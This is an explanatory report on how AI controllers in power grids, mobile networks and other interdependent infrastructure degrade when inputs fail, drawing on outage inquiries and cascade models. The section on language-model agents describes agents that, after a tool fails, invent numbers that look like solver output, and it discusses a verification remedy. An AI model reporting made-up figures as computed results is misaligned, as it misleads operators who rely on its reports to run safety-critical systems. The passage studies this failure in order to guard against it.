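# Graceful degradation of AI agents in interdependent critical infrastructure

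## What it means for an AI controller to degrade gracefully

A learned controller balances a small local grid by reading supply and demand over a data link every few seconds and setting a battery's output. The link fails on a hot evening, when demand is close to the most the grid can supply. The controller still has to set the battery's output, but its latest reading is already ten seconds old.

Graceful degradation means losing function step by step, least important first, as parts fail, instead of stopping or misbehaving all at once. It has become a pressing concern for AI because operators of power grids, mobile networks and transport systems are installing AI controllers, which are learned or language-model systems that set or recommend actions in infrastructure. To work, such a controller needs its upstream systems: power, measurements, network links, computing, staff who can step in,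 and often a model that another company hosts. Some of these depend in turn on the infrastructure that the controller helps to run, so a fault in the controller can spread through them and affect the controller again.

### Stopping, carrying on, or losing function in order

While its link is working, the controller on the local grid buys energy when it is cheap, keeps charge in reserve for the evening peak, and holds the frequency steady. Frequency is the rate at which the alternating current cycles, 50 or 60 times a second, and it falls when demand exceeds supply. The battery's own electronics can measure frequency, so when the link fails, the controller can stop buying energy, hold a cautious reserve, and keep correcting the frequency. If the battery runs low, frequency-sensitive switches can disconnect car chargers first, then homes, and the hospital last. Deliberately disconnecting some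 users so that the rest of the grid survives is called load shedding. Each stage is a degraded mode, a defined way of operating with some inputs or functions missing, and someone has to work out the order beforehand.

A fail-safe design is simpler. It stops and puts the equipment into a safe state, one in which staff can leave it without causing harm, as when a train's brakes clamp on after the air pressure drops. Whether a state is safe depends on conditions around the equipment. Switching off the battery harms nobody on a quiet night, but on the hot evening it removes supply the grid cannot spare and may begin a cascade, a run of failures in which each helps cause the next.

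Fail-operational designs continue at full function after a fault, usually because they include duplicates, such as a second controller or a second data link over another route. This protects against as many faults as there are spares, provided the spares do not share a cause of failure. Once the spares are used up, the controller needs a degraded mode. A good design will often combine the approaches, with duplicates for the most common faults, then a planned, stepwise reduction in function, and a stop only where stopping is harmless.

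All of this deals with failures that somebody foresaw. For unforeseen failures, David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, uses the term graceful extensibility. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines it as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprises challenge its boundaries. Its opposite is brittleness, a rapid collapse of performance once events push the system past those boundaries. An emergency department that reorganises after a mass-casualty accident shows graceful extensibility. The local grid's staff would also show it if they telephoned a factory and persuaded it to shut down a production line, which is not on any list of degraded modes.

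Woods also proposes measuring how much of its room for manoeuvre a system has used up. A system that has used all of it is saturated. A battery at full output may be holding the frequency perfectly and still be saturated, because it has no reserve left for the next disturbance. A controller that performs well up to saturation can look healthier than one that has already shed some load, yet be closer to collapse.

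*The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* continues Woods's argument, which he has made since 1987, against the common claim that better AI will remove the brittleness. He argues that every system has limits because its resources are finite, and that conditions keep changing. Better models extend those limits, and a good one may estimate a missing reading well from the readings that remain. But even the best model cannot recover information that has stopped arriving and that nothing else reveals. Woods adds that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, because staff quietly fill the gaps. If so, an operator who replaces those staff with a controller may lose the extensibility without noticing until the first surprise.

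### Four kinds of interdependence

Which functions a controller should give up last depends on who else relies on them. Strictly, two systems are interdependent only if each needs the other. The *Interdependency* entry in CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection, says this is rare and that writers often use the word for one-way dependence too. Power and communications are interdependent in the strict sense, because grid control needs communications and communications equipment needs power.

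The usual classification of interdependencies into four kinds comes from *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, uses the same four, and Penn State World Campus teaches them from long extracts of the paper.

- Physical: each infrastructure needs goods that the other delivers. A railway carries coal to a power station, which supplies the railway with electricity.
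- Cyber: an infrastructure's state depends on information that a network carries. Grid operators monitor and adjust distant equipment through computerised control systems, which need data from that equipment.
- Geographic: one local event can disturb several infrastructures because they stand close together. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, damage to the bridge can break both, though neither affects the other.
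- Logical: the link is none of the above and usually runs through human decisions. Cheap petrol brings holidaymakers onto the roads and causes congestion.

An AI controller adds cyber dependence wherever it replaces equipment that worked from local measurements alone. Geographic dependence can undo a fail-operational design, since one excavation can cut two data links that share a trench. Logical dependence gets the least attention. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) criticizes analysts for treating it as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely including it in their assessments. That omission matters more once software makes the decisions. When thousands of households respond to a cheap night tariff themselves, they charge their cars at different times and some forget. A program that charges all their cars makes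 demand respond to the price quickly and uniformly.

### Three kinds of AI controller

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in critical infrastructure, distinguishes narrow AI from "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems that adapt in context and use external tools. To analyze how narrow systems respond to lost inputs, it helps to divide them further by whether the learned part controls the equipment directly or feeds a conventional controller.

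A narrow learned controller maps measurements directly to settings. The one on the local grid might be a neural network that takes in twenty numbers and puts out one, the battery's power. Such a network has no built-in way to withhold an output. If a measurement is missing, the surrounding software must substitute a value, commonly the last reading or a zero, and the network computes an output as usual. The choice of substitute can do real damage. If the missing input is the frequency's deviation from its target, a zero means perfect balance, so the controller may leave the battery alone while the frequency falls. Repeating the last value gives the controller stale data, readings that still arrive but no longer describe the present state.

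Forecasting and optimisation models usually sit one step further from the equipment. The model predicts tomorrow's demand or computes a schedule, and a conventional controller follows it while correcting small errors. In logistics, for example, a forecast of parcel volumes feeds an ordinary routing program. When the model loses an input, the conventional controller normally carries on with the old schedule. The error is small at first but grows as conditions drift from the forecast, and the controller compensates until its reserves run out. Of the three kinds, this one gives people the most time to react, but the fault can also go unnoticed the longest.

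A language-model agent plans and acts over several steps using tools. It may query a database, run a power-flow solver (which computes how electricity will divide among the lines) and then propose or carry out a change. If a tool fails, the agent receives an error message or an empty result as text. It may then retry, try another tool, report the failure or make up a number. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) explains why a made-up number is hard to catch. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and nothing in that training enforces the physics of a grid, but the numbers it generates read as fluently as those from a solver.

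Their remedy is to report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check against physical and operating limits. When the check fails, the agent retries a limited number of times and, if those attempts fail, returns a plain failure message. In their car-charging test, a language model working without the solver left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the requested energy undelivered as the agent that had it. The test compared two designs and did not cut off a tool midway, so it gives only a rough idea of how much worse an agent might perform if it lost its solver and carried on. Even with working tools, another of their agents, which repairs simulated grids after the loss of a component, fixed 17 of 39 cases.

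Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, list what AI systems may do in novel conditions for which they have no adequate rules: fail to act, revert to brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. They took the list from earlier literature and did not test it, but it fits the examples above reasonably well. The network with a zero in the wrong place fails to act, the old schedule repeats earlier responses, and an agent that invents figures can behave erratically. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, links the common fault to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts in a way that suits its model of the world, but the model no longer matches the world.

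### What is already running

Forecasting is the most established use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning for forecasts and for recommendations to control-room staff. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that by October 2026 utilities were also using AI to decide which maintenance to do first. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Such a utility would struggle to show afterwards that a missing input had caused a bad decision.

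In 2025, the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, began piloting Genie, a set of language-model agents that only advise staff. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the agents read requests to take equipment out of service, compare them with past outages, flag discrepancies and point staff to the relevant procedures. The operator's *2025 Year in Review* gives Genie's purpose as managing planned maintenance requests. If Genie stops, staff can read the documents themselves, though more slowly, as long as enough of them remember how.

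Kraken, a British energy software company, schedules car charging and home heating across a "virtual power plant", a large number of household devices controlled together as a single source. In March 2025 the plant covered more than 270,000 devices and 1.7 gigawatts, according to Kraken's *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025). That is slightly more than the capacity of one of the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point. By July it had passed 2 gigawatts, according to Evison's *Kraken hits 2GW for Virtual Power Plant* (2025). Kraken typically reaches the devices through their manufacturers' cloud services, so what each device does when such a service fails matters to the whole grid. When Kraken compares its schedules with unmanaged charging, it assumes that an unmanaged car charges as soon as its owner plugs it in. That is a sensible fallback for one driver, but if very many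 cars adopted it on the same evening, they would add their demand at the worst hour for the grid.

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian also acts on the radio access network (RAN), the antennas and equipment that connect mobile phones. *AI agents for mobile network* (Geelen) describes a group of language-model agents that search public sources for coming events, check whether nearby antennas can carry the crowd, and then reallocate capacity or change settings themselves. The system started work in November 2025 and triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) reports that it checked 611 mobile sites during the February 2026 Carnival and adjusted the five that reached peak load. These are the company's own figures, and they measure speed and workload. They don't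 show what happens to an antenna if Google's Gemini model, on which the agents run, becomes unreachable halfway through a change.

### How much time there is

The same loss can be trivial or disastrous, depending on how quickly the surrounding process changes. On a power grid, the relevant times range from milliseconds to hours.

| Timescale | What happens on the grid | Consequence for an AI controller |
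|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection relays detect a fault and open circuit breakers | Only local, automatic equipment is fast enough |
| Seconds | Generators and batteries correct the frequency | A local learned controller can take part, but its fallback must be ready beforehand |
| Minutes | Human operators read alarms, make calls and change schedules | Advice is useful, and a person can take control |
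| Hours | Operators and repair crews restore supply | A controller can help to plan, with people approving the steps |

Sharma and Pursiainen similarly match human oversight to speed. They would let machines act alone where people are physically too slow, as in millisecond load balancing. In steady operation, a person would supervise and could override the AI. When service is being restored, a person would have to approve each high-consequence action in advance, and in a crisis people would set the goals and limits within which the AI works. A system can pass through all of these conditions within an hour during a single event, so the division of authority has to change while the event is under way.

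The controller must detect the loss and switch to a degraded mode before the process leaves its limits, and that mode must last until the missing input returns or people take over. The local grid illustrates the second requirement. Suppose the battery holds 3 megawatt-hours and is covering a shortfall of 1.5 megawatts, which it can do for two hours. If crews need six hours to restore full supply and the controller keeps every customer connected, they will all lose power after two hours. Disconnecting 1 megawatt of car charging at the start cuts the shortfall to 0.5 megawatts, and the battery lasts the full six hours. If the controller waits an hour before disconnecting anything, the battery will be half empty, and the controller must disconnect 1.2 megawatts to make the remaining charge last five more hours.

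## List what the controller depends on and find the loops

The plan to make the local grid's battery last six hours works only if the controller also keeps running for six hours. The controller depends on other batteries, radio masts and data centres, many of which belong to other companies, so the designer has to find out about each one. The most worrying dependencies are those that need something the agent controls, because an agent that disconnects the wrong line can cut off its own data link.

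### One row for each upstream system

A hypothetical agent operates at a substation, which lowers the voltage of power from the transmission lines and sends it to neighbourhoods along lines called feeders. The agent decides which feeders stay connected. Its model runs in a cloud region, a group of data centres 300 kilometres away, and the agent reaches the model through a nearby mobile radio site.

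| Upstream system | Who runs it | Backup | Sign of loss | Needs what the agent controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation power | Grid operator | 8-hour battery | Voltage alarm | Yes |
| Sensors | Grid operator | Same battery | Missing or frozen readings | Yes |
| Radio site | Mobile operator | 4-hour battery | Messages time out | Yes, feeder 3 |
| Satellite timing | Foreign governments | Unknown | None at first; clocks drift | No |
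| Cloud region | Cloud company | 48 hours of generator fuel | Requests time out | No |
| Model provider | AI company | None | Errors, or different answers after an update | No |
| Repair staff | Grid operator | Two people on call | Unanswered calls | Yes, through their phones |

You can fill in the first column by tracing a single decision from the sensor reading to the movement of the switch and writing down everything it passes through. A repair should be traced the same way, because the people and tools that would fix the agent have dependencies too. Timing is a dependency that is easy to miss. *6G Resilience* (Alves, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) points out that mobile base stations and energy systems both take precise time from navigation satellites, whose weak signals are easy to jam. One jammer could therefore disturb both the radio link and the grid measurements at once.

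"Unknown" is an acceptable entry in the backup column, since the designer can use it to see whom to contact. Any figure should come from a test, because old batteries hold less than their rated charge.

The last column requires tracing more than one step. Repair staff, for example, depend on the agent indirectly because their phones use the radio site, which draws power from feeder 3, and the agent can disconnect feeder 3.

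### Writing the map as logic

With seven rows, a designer can find the loops by hand. For larger systems, *On Hardening Problems in Critical Infrastructure Systems* (Banerjee, Basu and Sen, 2017) uses an implicative interdependency model, which gives every part a logical rule. For example, "A works if B and C both work, or if D works" becomes A ← BC + D, where BC means "B and C" and the plus sign means "or". A computer marks the parts that fail first, applies all the rules, marks whatever fails next, and repeats until nothing changes.

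One example has three power parts (a1 to a3) and four communication parts (b1 to b4). Parts a2 and a3 fail at the start, and within three steps all seven have failed.

| Part | Works if | Fails at step |
|---|---|---|
| a2 | b2 works | 0 |
| a3 | b4 works | 0 |
| b2 | a1 and a2 work | 1 |
| b3 | a2 works, or a1 and a3 both do | 1 |
| b4 | a3 works | 1 |
| a1 | b2 works | 2 |
| b1 | a1 or a2 works | 3 |

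The operator can use the same rules to decide what to protect. If a2 is made immune to failure, only a3 and b4 fail. Making a3 immune instead saves only a3 and b4, and the other five still fail.

Banerjee and colleagues also describe a loop between a generator and a control centre. The generator needs signals from the control centre, which needs electricity from the generator or from a battery. Once the battery is flat, the rules allow two stable outcomes, one where both work and one where neither does. If both stop, reapplying the rules will never restart them. So every loop needs at least one outside means of restarting it, such as a charged battery, a hand-operated switch or a phone on another network.

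Banerjee and colleagues say the main challenge is writing accurate rules. They suggest analyzing the infrastructure carefully or consulting experts, and they assume that someone can write such rules. The rules cover parts that fail, but not a fully working part that disconnects the wrong customer, so the designer also has to add an AI controller's possible actions to the map.

Another weakness of the original model is that it treats each part as either working or failed. *A New Model to Analyze Power and Communication System Intra-and-Inter Dependencies* (Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) adds a state of reduced operation, so each part scores 2 for full operation, 1 for reduced and 0 for failed. Its "and" operator takes the lowest score among its inputs, and its "or" takes the highest. A third operator gives 2 if all inputs are at 2, 0 if all have failed, and 1 otherwise. It suits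 equipment that collects data from many places and can keep working when some of that data is missing.

Roy and colleagues compare the two models by simulating an attack on one substation in a small test grid. Two communication nodes stop receiving that substation's data but still hear from others. In the two-state model, both nodes fail outright, and the control centres lose data from two to four further points on the grid, depending on the cabling. In the three-state model, the nodes drop to reduced operation and the cascade stops there. Roy and colleagues conclude that their three-state model is more accurate because it led to better estimates of the grid's voltages. But fewer predicted losses leave more measurements to estimate from, so this test would favour the more optimistic model whether or not its predictions were right.

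A score of 1 is also rather coarse for an AI controller, because it covers both an agent that has lost one of its twenty sensors and an agent that has lost nineteen. A later version, in *Identification and Mitigation of False Data Injection* (2021), at least separates communication equipment that runs at a reduced level because of false data from equipment whose dependencies have failed. This distinction is important for an agent because it may notice a missing reading but act on a false one.

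Two recent studies used the three-state model on a standard test grid with 118 junctions. Graham, Webster and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks*, simulated an extreme storm by disabling 37 of the grid's 107 substations, which left about 60% of the network's operability. Since the storm itself took out 35% of the substations, much of the loss probably came from the initial damage rather than the cascade. Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026), in *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, found that in the most damaging scenarios communication equipment failed at about 2.5 times the rate of the power junctions. Protecting some of the nodes on communication rings made almost no difference, probably because traffic could travel around the ring in the other direction, but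 protecting certain gateways helped more. An agent that reaches its sensors through a single gateway should treat that gateway as a likely weak point. Neither study models a real utility, and percolation models are better suited to the general question of when failures spread.

### Adding hours to the map

In Roy and colleagues' rules, a substation battery is simply one more source of power, with no limit on how long it lasts. In a long blackout that limit decides everything. Suppose a blackout hits the invented substation, its radio site and the cloud region at the same moment. The agent needs all three, so its time is the smallest of the three backups:

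min(8, 4, 48) = 4 hours

At hour 4 the radio site's battery runs out and the agent loses its connection to its model, although the substation has four hours of battery left and the cloud region has 44 hours of fuel. A bigger substation battery would not help. Extending the radio site's battery to ten hours would keep the agent connected until hour 8, when the substation's battery runs out. Adding a second link, such as a fibre cable through an exchange with a six-hour battery, would keep it connected until hour 6.

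Alternatives that run down at the same time last as long as the longest one. If one stays idle until the other is empty, their times add together. How long the agent can keep running also depends on what fails first. In a blackout the shortest backup lasts four hours, but if the model provider goes down, the agent has no backup time.

The substation battery lasts four hours longer than the link, but that time helps only if something at the substation can use it. Alves and colleagues recommend local computing for this reason. A small learned controller inside the substation could regulate voltage and isolate faults without the network, as long as it has power.

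They also suggest that batteries at mobile sites could feed electricity back to the grid when demand peaks. That is attractive on an ordinary evening but creates a loop. If the substation agent drains half of the radio site's battery at six o'clock, a blackout at seven leaves the agent with two hours of radio contact instead of four. A battery reserve that the agent cannot use would solve this.

### Texas: shedding load that supplied the power stations

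In February 2021, extreme cold froze gas wells and power stations across Texas. To prevent a total blackout, the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered load shedding that lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages. The official inquiry is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by the US energy regulator (FERC) and the organisation that oversees North American grid reliability (NERC).

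Some of the circuits that utilities cut powered gas wells and processing plants, which supplied fuel to gas-fired power stations. The load-shedding plans exempted hospitals and police stations, but not most of the gas facilities that the inquiry surveyed. ERCOT ordered the cuts and local utilities carried them out, but ERCOT did not anticipate that the cuts would affect the gas supply. The state's form for registering critical customers excluded "field services", which could have deterred gas producers from applying.

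The cold started the crisis, and this loop made it worse by an unknown amount. The inquiry attributes 23.5% of the fall in gas production to loss of power in one passage and 21.5% in another, and FERC's own summary uses the lower figure. Both figures include outages from power lines that the weather brought down, which the investigators could not separate from deliberate cuts. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel trouble, 60% had it before the shedding began.

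The failure is harder to excuse because the loop had already been documented. An inquiry into a 2011 cold spell had named load shedding among the three main causes of lost gas production. People made the cuts in 2021, but an agent working from the same customer lists would have cut off the same wells faster.

Protecting more customers means the remaining cuts fall on fewer people. Utilities in Texas already had to exclude hospitals and other critical customers from rotating blackouts, along with at least a quarter of demand reserved for automatic emergency shedding, and they struggled to rotate the blackouts among everyone else. A Texas law passed that June set up a committee to map the electricity supply chain and update the map every year. It also gives gas facilities critical status only if they have prepared to operate in a weather emergency, which seems sensible because supplying power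 to a frozen well does little good.

### Rogers: repairing a network without a network

Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, lost its mobile, internet and home-phone services nationwide for about 26 hours from 8 July 2022, affecting more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian telecoms regulator, traces the outage to a change made at 4:43 that morning. Staff deleted a filter that limited the routing information reaching the core routers, which direct the company's traffic, and within two minutes the core began to fail under the flood of data. The change was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. A risk-scoring algorithm had first rated the upgrade as high risk, then lowered the rating after the earlier phases went well, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory.

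Engineers normally reach distant routers through a management network. At Rogers that network ran over the same core, so it failed too, and the operations centre had no backup link from another company. Staff also struggled to call each other because their phones used Rogers. The company had to send out SIM cards from rival operators and dispatch people to the routers. Without the error logs, engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

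A phone that loses its own network can often make an emergency call on another. Many Rogers phones did not switch because the radio masts were still transmitting after the core failed, and the phones could still detect them. Public alerts had a similar problem. Rogers's message centre accepted an alert and confirmed receipt, but the company could not deliver alerts to its customers' phones. For the "sign of loss" column, the best signal comes from the far end of the chain, such as whether a test phone has received the message.

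Rogers has since built a separate management network, bought backup links from other companies and given its crisis teams phones on rival networks. It also decided to split the mobile and fixed-line cores, work that Xona Partners still described as unfinished. In July 2024, the CRTC wrote to Rogers that the company had confirmed implementing all the measures (*Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball*, 2024).

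An agent that reconfigures a telecoms network and reaches its model over that same network is in the same position as the Rogers engineers, because one bad change can remove its means of reversing that change. The agent needs either a separate path to the equipment or equipment that automatically restores its previous settings if the agent does not confirm the change within a few minutes.

### Dependencies that several operators share

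The substation's table lists a cloud region and a model provider. A railway, a water company and a mobile operator may list the same two in theirs. If either one failed, all four infrastructures could lose their controllers in the same minute. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate parts fail together because they share a cause. Only someone who compared the four tables would see the risk.

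Agents bought from different vendors may still share dependencies. Thapa and colleagues list what an AI system needs besides its model, including training data, software libraries, document collections, hardware, cloud services and the channels that deliver updates. Two vendors may rent the same cloud or build on the same model. A shared update channel is especially awkward because a faulty update can introduce the same error into every agent while they all keep running and answering promptly. The agents may then all react in the same way at once.

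Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues, in *Threat-agnostic resilience*, distinguish redundancy (having duplicates) from diversity (having different kinds of component). Running the same model in two cloud regions is redundancy, which protects against a fire in one data centre but not against a fault in the model. A simple rule-based controller at the substation adds diversity, provided it does not take its settings from the agent it is meant to replace.

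A shared cloud region can also create a dependency loop across several companies. The region gets its power from a utility, and if its backup generators run out of fuel during an outage, the agents helping to restore the grid stop too. The utility may not know that those agents run there, just as the Texas utilities did not know which wells supplied the power stations.

The evidence for this kind of concentration is weaker than for the loops in Texas and at Rogers. Thapa and colleagues base their argument on a qualitative synthesis of existing work, and their main example, a grid assistant that gives unsafe advice after an attacker tampers with one of its sources, is hypothetical. This makes the mechanism plausible, but an operator cannot use it to estimate how likely or how large a joint failure would be. The Rogers outage gives some idea of how widely a shared supplier's failure can spread,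 since it affected banks, hospitals, transport services and energy companies, but these customers shared a network, not a model.

An operator can ask its vendors which models, cloud regions and update channels they use, and write the answers into its contracts so that they stay current. A regulator or an industry body should compare those answers across companies. The Texas mapping committee, which brings together the heads of the state's gas and electricity regulators and of ERCOT, is one model for this.

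## Work out whether coupling will spread a failure or stop it

A dependency map shows where a failure could spread, but not how far. That depends on coupling, the extent to which the state of one system changes the state of another. Coupling a grid to a communications network gives a fault a new route, but it also lets operators see the fault and act on it. Researchers have simulated both effects and reached different conclusions about which is stronger. Much of the difference comes from how they model equipment that has lost its control signal.

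### Two networks that bring each other down

The best-known model comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Take a power grid and a communications network with equal numbers of nodes. Each power node supplies one communication node, which in return controls that power node. Within each network, the links run at random. The cascade then goes as follows:

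1. Remove a random share of the power nodes, along with the communication nodes that depend on them.
2. In the grid, find the largest cluster of nodes that still have links to one another. Every node outside it stops working.
3. Remove the partners of those nodes from the communications network, and keep only the largest cluster there.
4. Take the new losses back to the grid, and repeat until a round removes nothing.

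Failures keep passing back and forth because the two networks connect their nodes differently. A node well inside the grid's largest cluster may have a partner on the edge of the communications network, and it stops working when that partner fails.

The outcome follows from one equation. Let k be the average number of links that a node has within its own network, p the share of nodes left after the initial damage, and P the share that still works at the end. A node works if it survived the damage, which has probability p, and if it also has a link to the working cluster in both networks. With random wiring, the chance that none of its links in one network reaches that cluster is exp(−kP). The chance that at least one does is therefore 1 − exp(−kP), and the node needs this twice:

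P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

For a single network, the equation is the same without the square. Solving both for k = 4 gives these results:

| Nodes left after the damage | Single network: nodes working | Coupled pair: nodes working |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as p falls and disappears only when p reaches 1/k, or 0.25. The coupled pair still has about 31% of its nodes working when p is at its threshold of 2.4554/k, or about 0.61, but has none working just below it.

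An operator might get little warning of a collapse. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews simulations of 128,000-node networks with damage right at the threshold. The working share fell, then stayed almost level for many rounds before some runs dropped to zero and others survived. During the level stretch, nobody could have predicted the outcome of a run from the working share alone.

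For k = 4, though, collapse requires the loss of 39% of a grid, which few disasters cause. After a loss of 10%, the coupled pair does nearly as well as the single network. Sparser networks are much more fragile. With three links per node, the pair collapses after losing 18% of its nodes, and with fewer than about 2.46 links per node, it cannot hold together even undamaged.

Hubs, nodes with unusually many links, make a single network robust to random failures because a random failure rarely hits one. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that this advantage disappears when two networks are coupled. A hub may then depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and the hub fails if that node loses them. A data gateway that serves twenty substations has this weakness if it takes its power from the end of a single rural line.

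### Reducing the dependence

In practice, some nodes can manage without the other network. Havlin and colleagues give the example of a communication server whose emergency power supply starts when the local power station shuts down. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models a pair of networks in which only a share of the nodes in each depend on the other. The pair collapses abruptly, as before, when that share is large, but the working cluster shrinks gradually when it is small, although failures still pass back and forth.

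How many nodes must be self-sufficient? Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, derive the critical dependent share, q, below which the abrupt collapse disappears. For two random networks:

q = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k

With k = 4 this gives 0.5, so half the nodes need to be self-sufficient. In their version, the initial damage hits both networks. By their equations, a fully dependent pair collapses suddenly once each network has lost about 22% of its nodes. If half the nodes are self-sufficient, the working part of the pair shrinks continuously and reaches zero only when each network has lost 50%.

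This result may not hold for real infrastructure, because it assumes that links can join any two nodes, however far apart. Power lines mostly join nearby places. Bashan and colleagues represent that with a lattice, a square grid in which each node links only to its neighbours. There the critical share is zero, so any dependence produces an abrupt collapse. A single lattice fails when 59.3% of its nodes are left, but a fully dependent pair fails when 82.6% are left. If power grids behave like lattices, a utility that installs backup supplies at 90% of its sites can survive more damage, but its network could still collapse suddenly.

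Thresholds are this sharp only in very large networks. Bashan and colleagues simulated lattices of 16 million nodes, while a national transmission grid may have a few thousand. In a network that small, the threshold becomes a range of damage within which the network collapses in some simulation runs but not in others.

A designer can also weaken each dependence instead of removing some of them. *Cascading failures in coupled networks* (Liu, Li and Jia, 2016) models nodes that keep running when their partners fail but lose each of their links with a certain probability. That probability also determines whether the two networks collapse abruptly or gradually. This partial loss roughly corresponds to a degraded mode. Backup power reduces the number of nodes that need the other network, while a good degraded mode reduces how much a node loses when its partner in that network fails.

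### Connections that carry load away

In all these models, a link between networks can only pass on damage, but a connection between two power grids can also carry surplus load to a neighbour with room for it. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this with a sandpile model. Grains of sand, which stand for load, land on random nodes. A node with too many grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may then topple.

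They started with two almost separate networks and added connections. As the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance of a cascade through more than half of one network fell by 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the load. With still more connections the chance rose again, because load from the other network could spread across more easily. Each new connection also raised the total load the two networks could hold, so there was more load that could feed a cascade.

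Even at the number of connections that best protected one network, small cascades became more frequent, and the largest cascades across both networks together grew. A grid owner who chooses that number to protect its own customers may therefore increase the risk to everyone else.

The model is very abstract. Sand moves only to the next node, while electricity redistributes over the whole grid at once, so the 7.5% is not a target for a real utility. But the trade-off applies to software as well as to power lines. A program that moves computing work from data centres in a strained region to those in the next region also connects two grids, and it helps as long as the second grid has capacity to spare.

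### What the equipment does without its controller

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, simulated a control centre that measures a grid and acts on it through a communications network. This is the type of coupling that matters most for an AI controller.

Their grid is a model of the Polish transmission system, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines and transformers. They copied the grid's layout for the communications network, because control cables often follow power lines, and then rewired 10% of the communications links at random. They connected a chosen share of the power nodes to this network and put the control centre at its most central point.

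Each run began with the failure of a random 5% of the power nodes, about 119 of them. The simulation then repeated four steps:

1. Compute how power redistributes itself over the remaining lines.
2. If the grid has split into parts, balance supply and demand in each part, first by adjusting generators slightly and then by shedding load or disconnecting generators.
3. Let the control centre collect measurements from every node it can reach, compute the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines, and send out the commands.
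4. Disconnect the most overloaded line, as its protection equipment would.

A run ended when no line was above its limit or after 30 simulated minutes. Korkali and colleagues counted it as a success if the grid still served at least half of the original demand, and they ran 1,000 random failures for each estimate. They compared three designs:

| Design | When a node loses power | When a node loses communication | Effect of connecting more nodes |
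|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Its communication equipment keeps running on batteries | Local automatic control carries on | Helps |
| Intermediate | Its communication equipment may fail; the more local demand is cut, the likelier this is | Local automatic control carries on | Helps, but less |
| Vulnerable | Its communication equipment fails | Its generators and customers disconnect at once | Harms |

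The chance of success rose with every increase in coupling in the Ideal and Intermediate designs, but fell steadily in the Vulnerable design. Korkali and colleagues also ran the model of Buldyrev and colleagues on the same layout, and in that model, more coupling always did harm. When they replaced the Polish layout with four artificial ones, full coupling in the Intermediate design still gave better results than no coupling.

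Coupling helped because the control centre could relieve overloaded lines before they disconnected. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, failures in the communications network could disable power nodes, but the network could not prevent any failures, so the best amount of coupling had to be none.

The most useful comparison for a designer is between the Intermediate and Vulnerable designs. Both have the same skilful control centre, and in both the centre loses contact with parts of the grid as the cascade grows. According to the paper's methods section, the designs differ in one rule: equipment that loses contact either continues under local control or disconnects. That was enough to turn coupling from a benefit into a harm. (A figure caption gives a second difference, that in the Vulnerable design a power failure always takes out the communication node. The comparison may therefore be a little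 less clean than the methods section suggests.)

So the value of the connection depends on the fallback, the simpler behaviour or controller that takes over when the main controller cannot be relied on. Disconnecting a generator is not a safe fallback for a damaged grid, just as switching off the battery was not safe on the hot evening. If the fallback is local control, the grid loses only the centre's help at that node when the link fails.

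Korkali and colleagues call the Vulnerable design extreme and unrealistic, because engineers build grid equipment to keep working without its communications. That is true of conventional equipment, but AI controllers could bring the Vulnerable design back. For example, a utility might replace a local voltage regulator with a learned controller in a distant data centre, then remove the old regulator to save on maintenance. If the communications link failed, the equipment would have no control, and its protection may soon disconnect it.

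These results show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. An earlier version, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014), also reports the average share of demand served. By that measure, coupling did only slight harm in the Vulnerable design. The researchers preferred to count successes because their power-flow calculation becomes inaccurate in very large cascades, which weigh heavily in an average.

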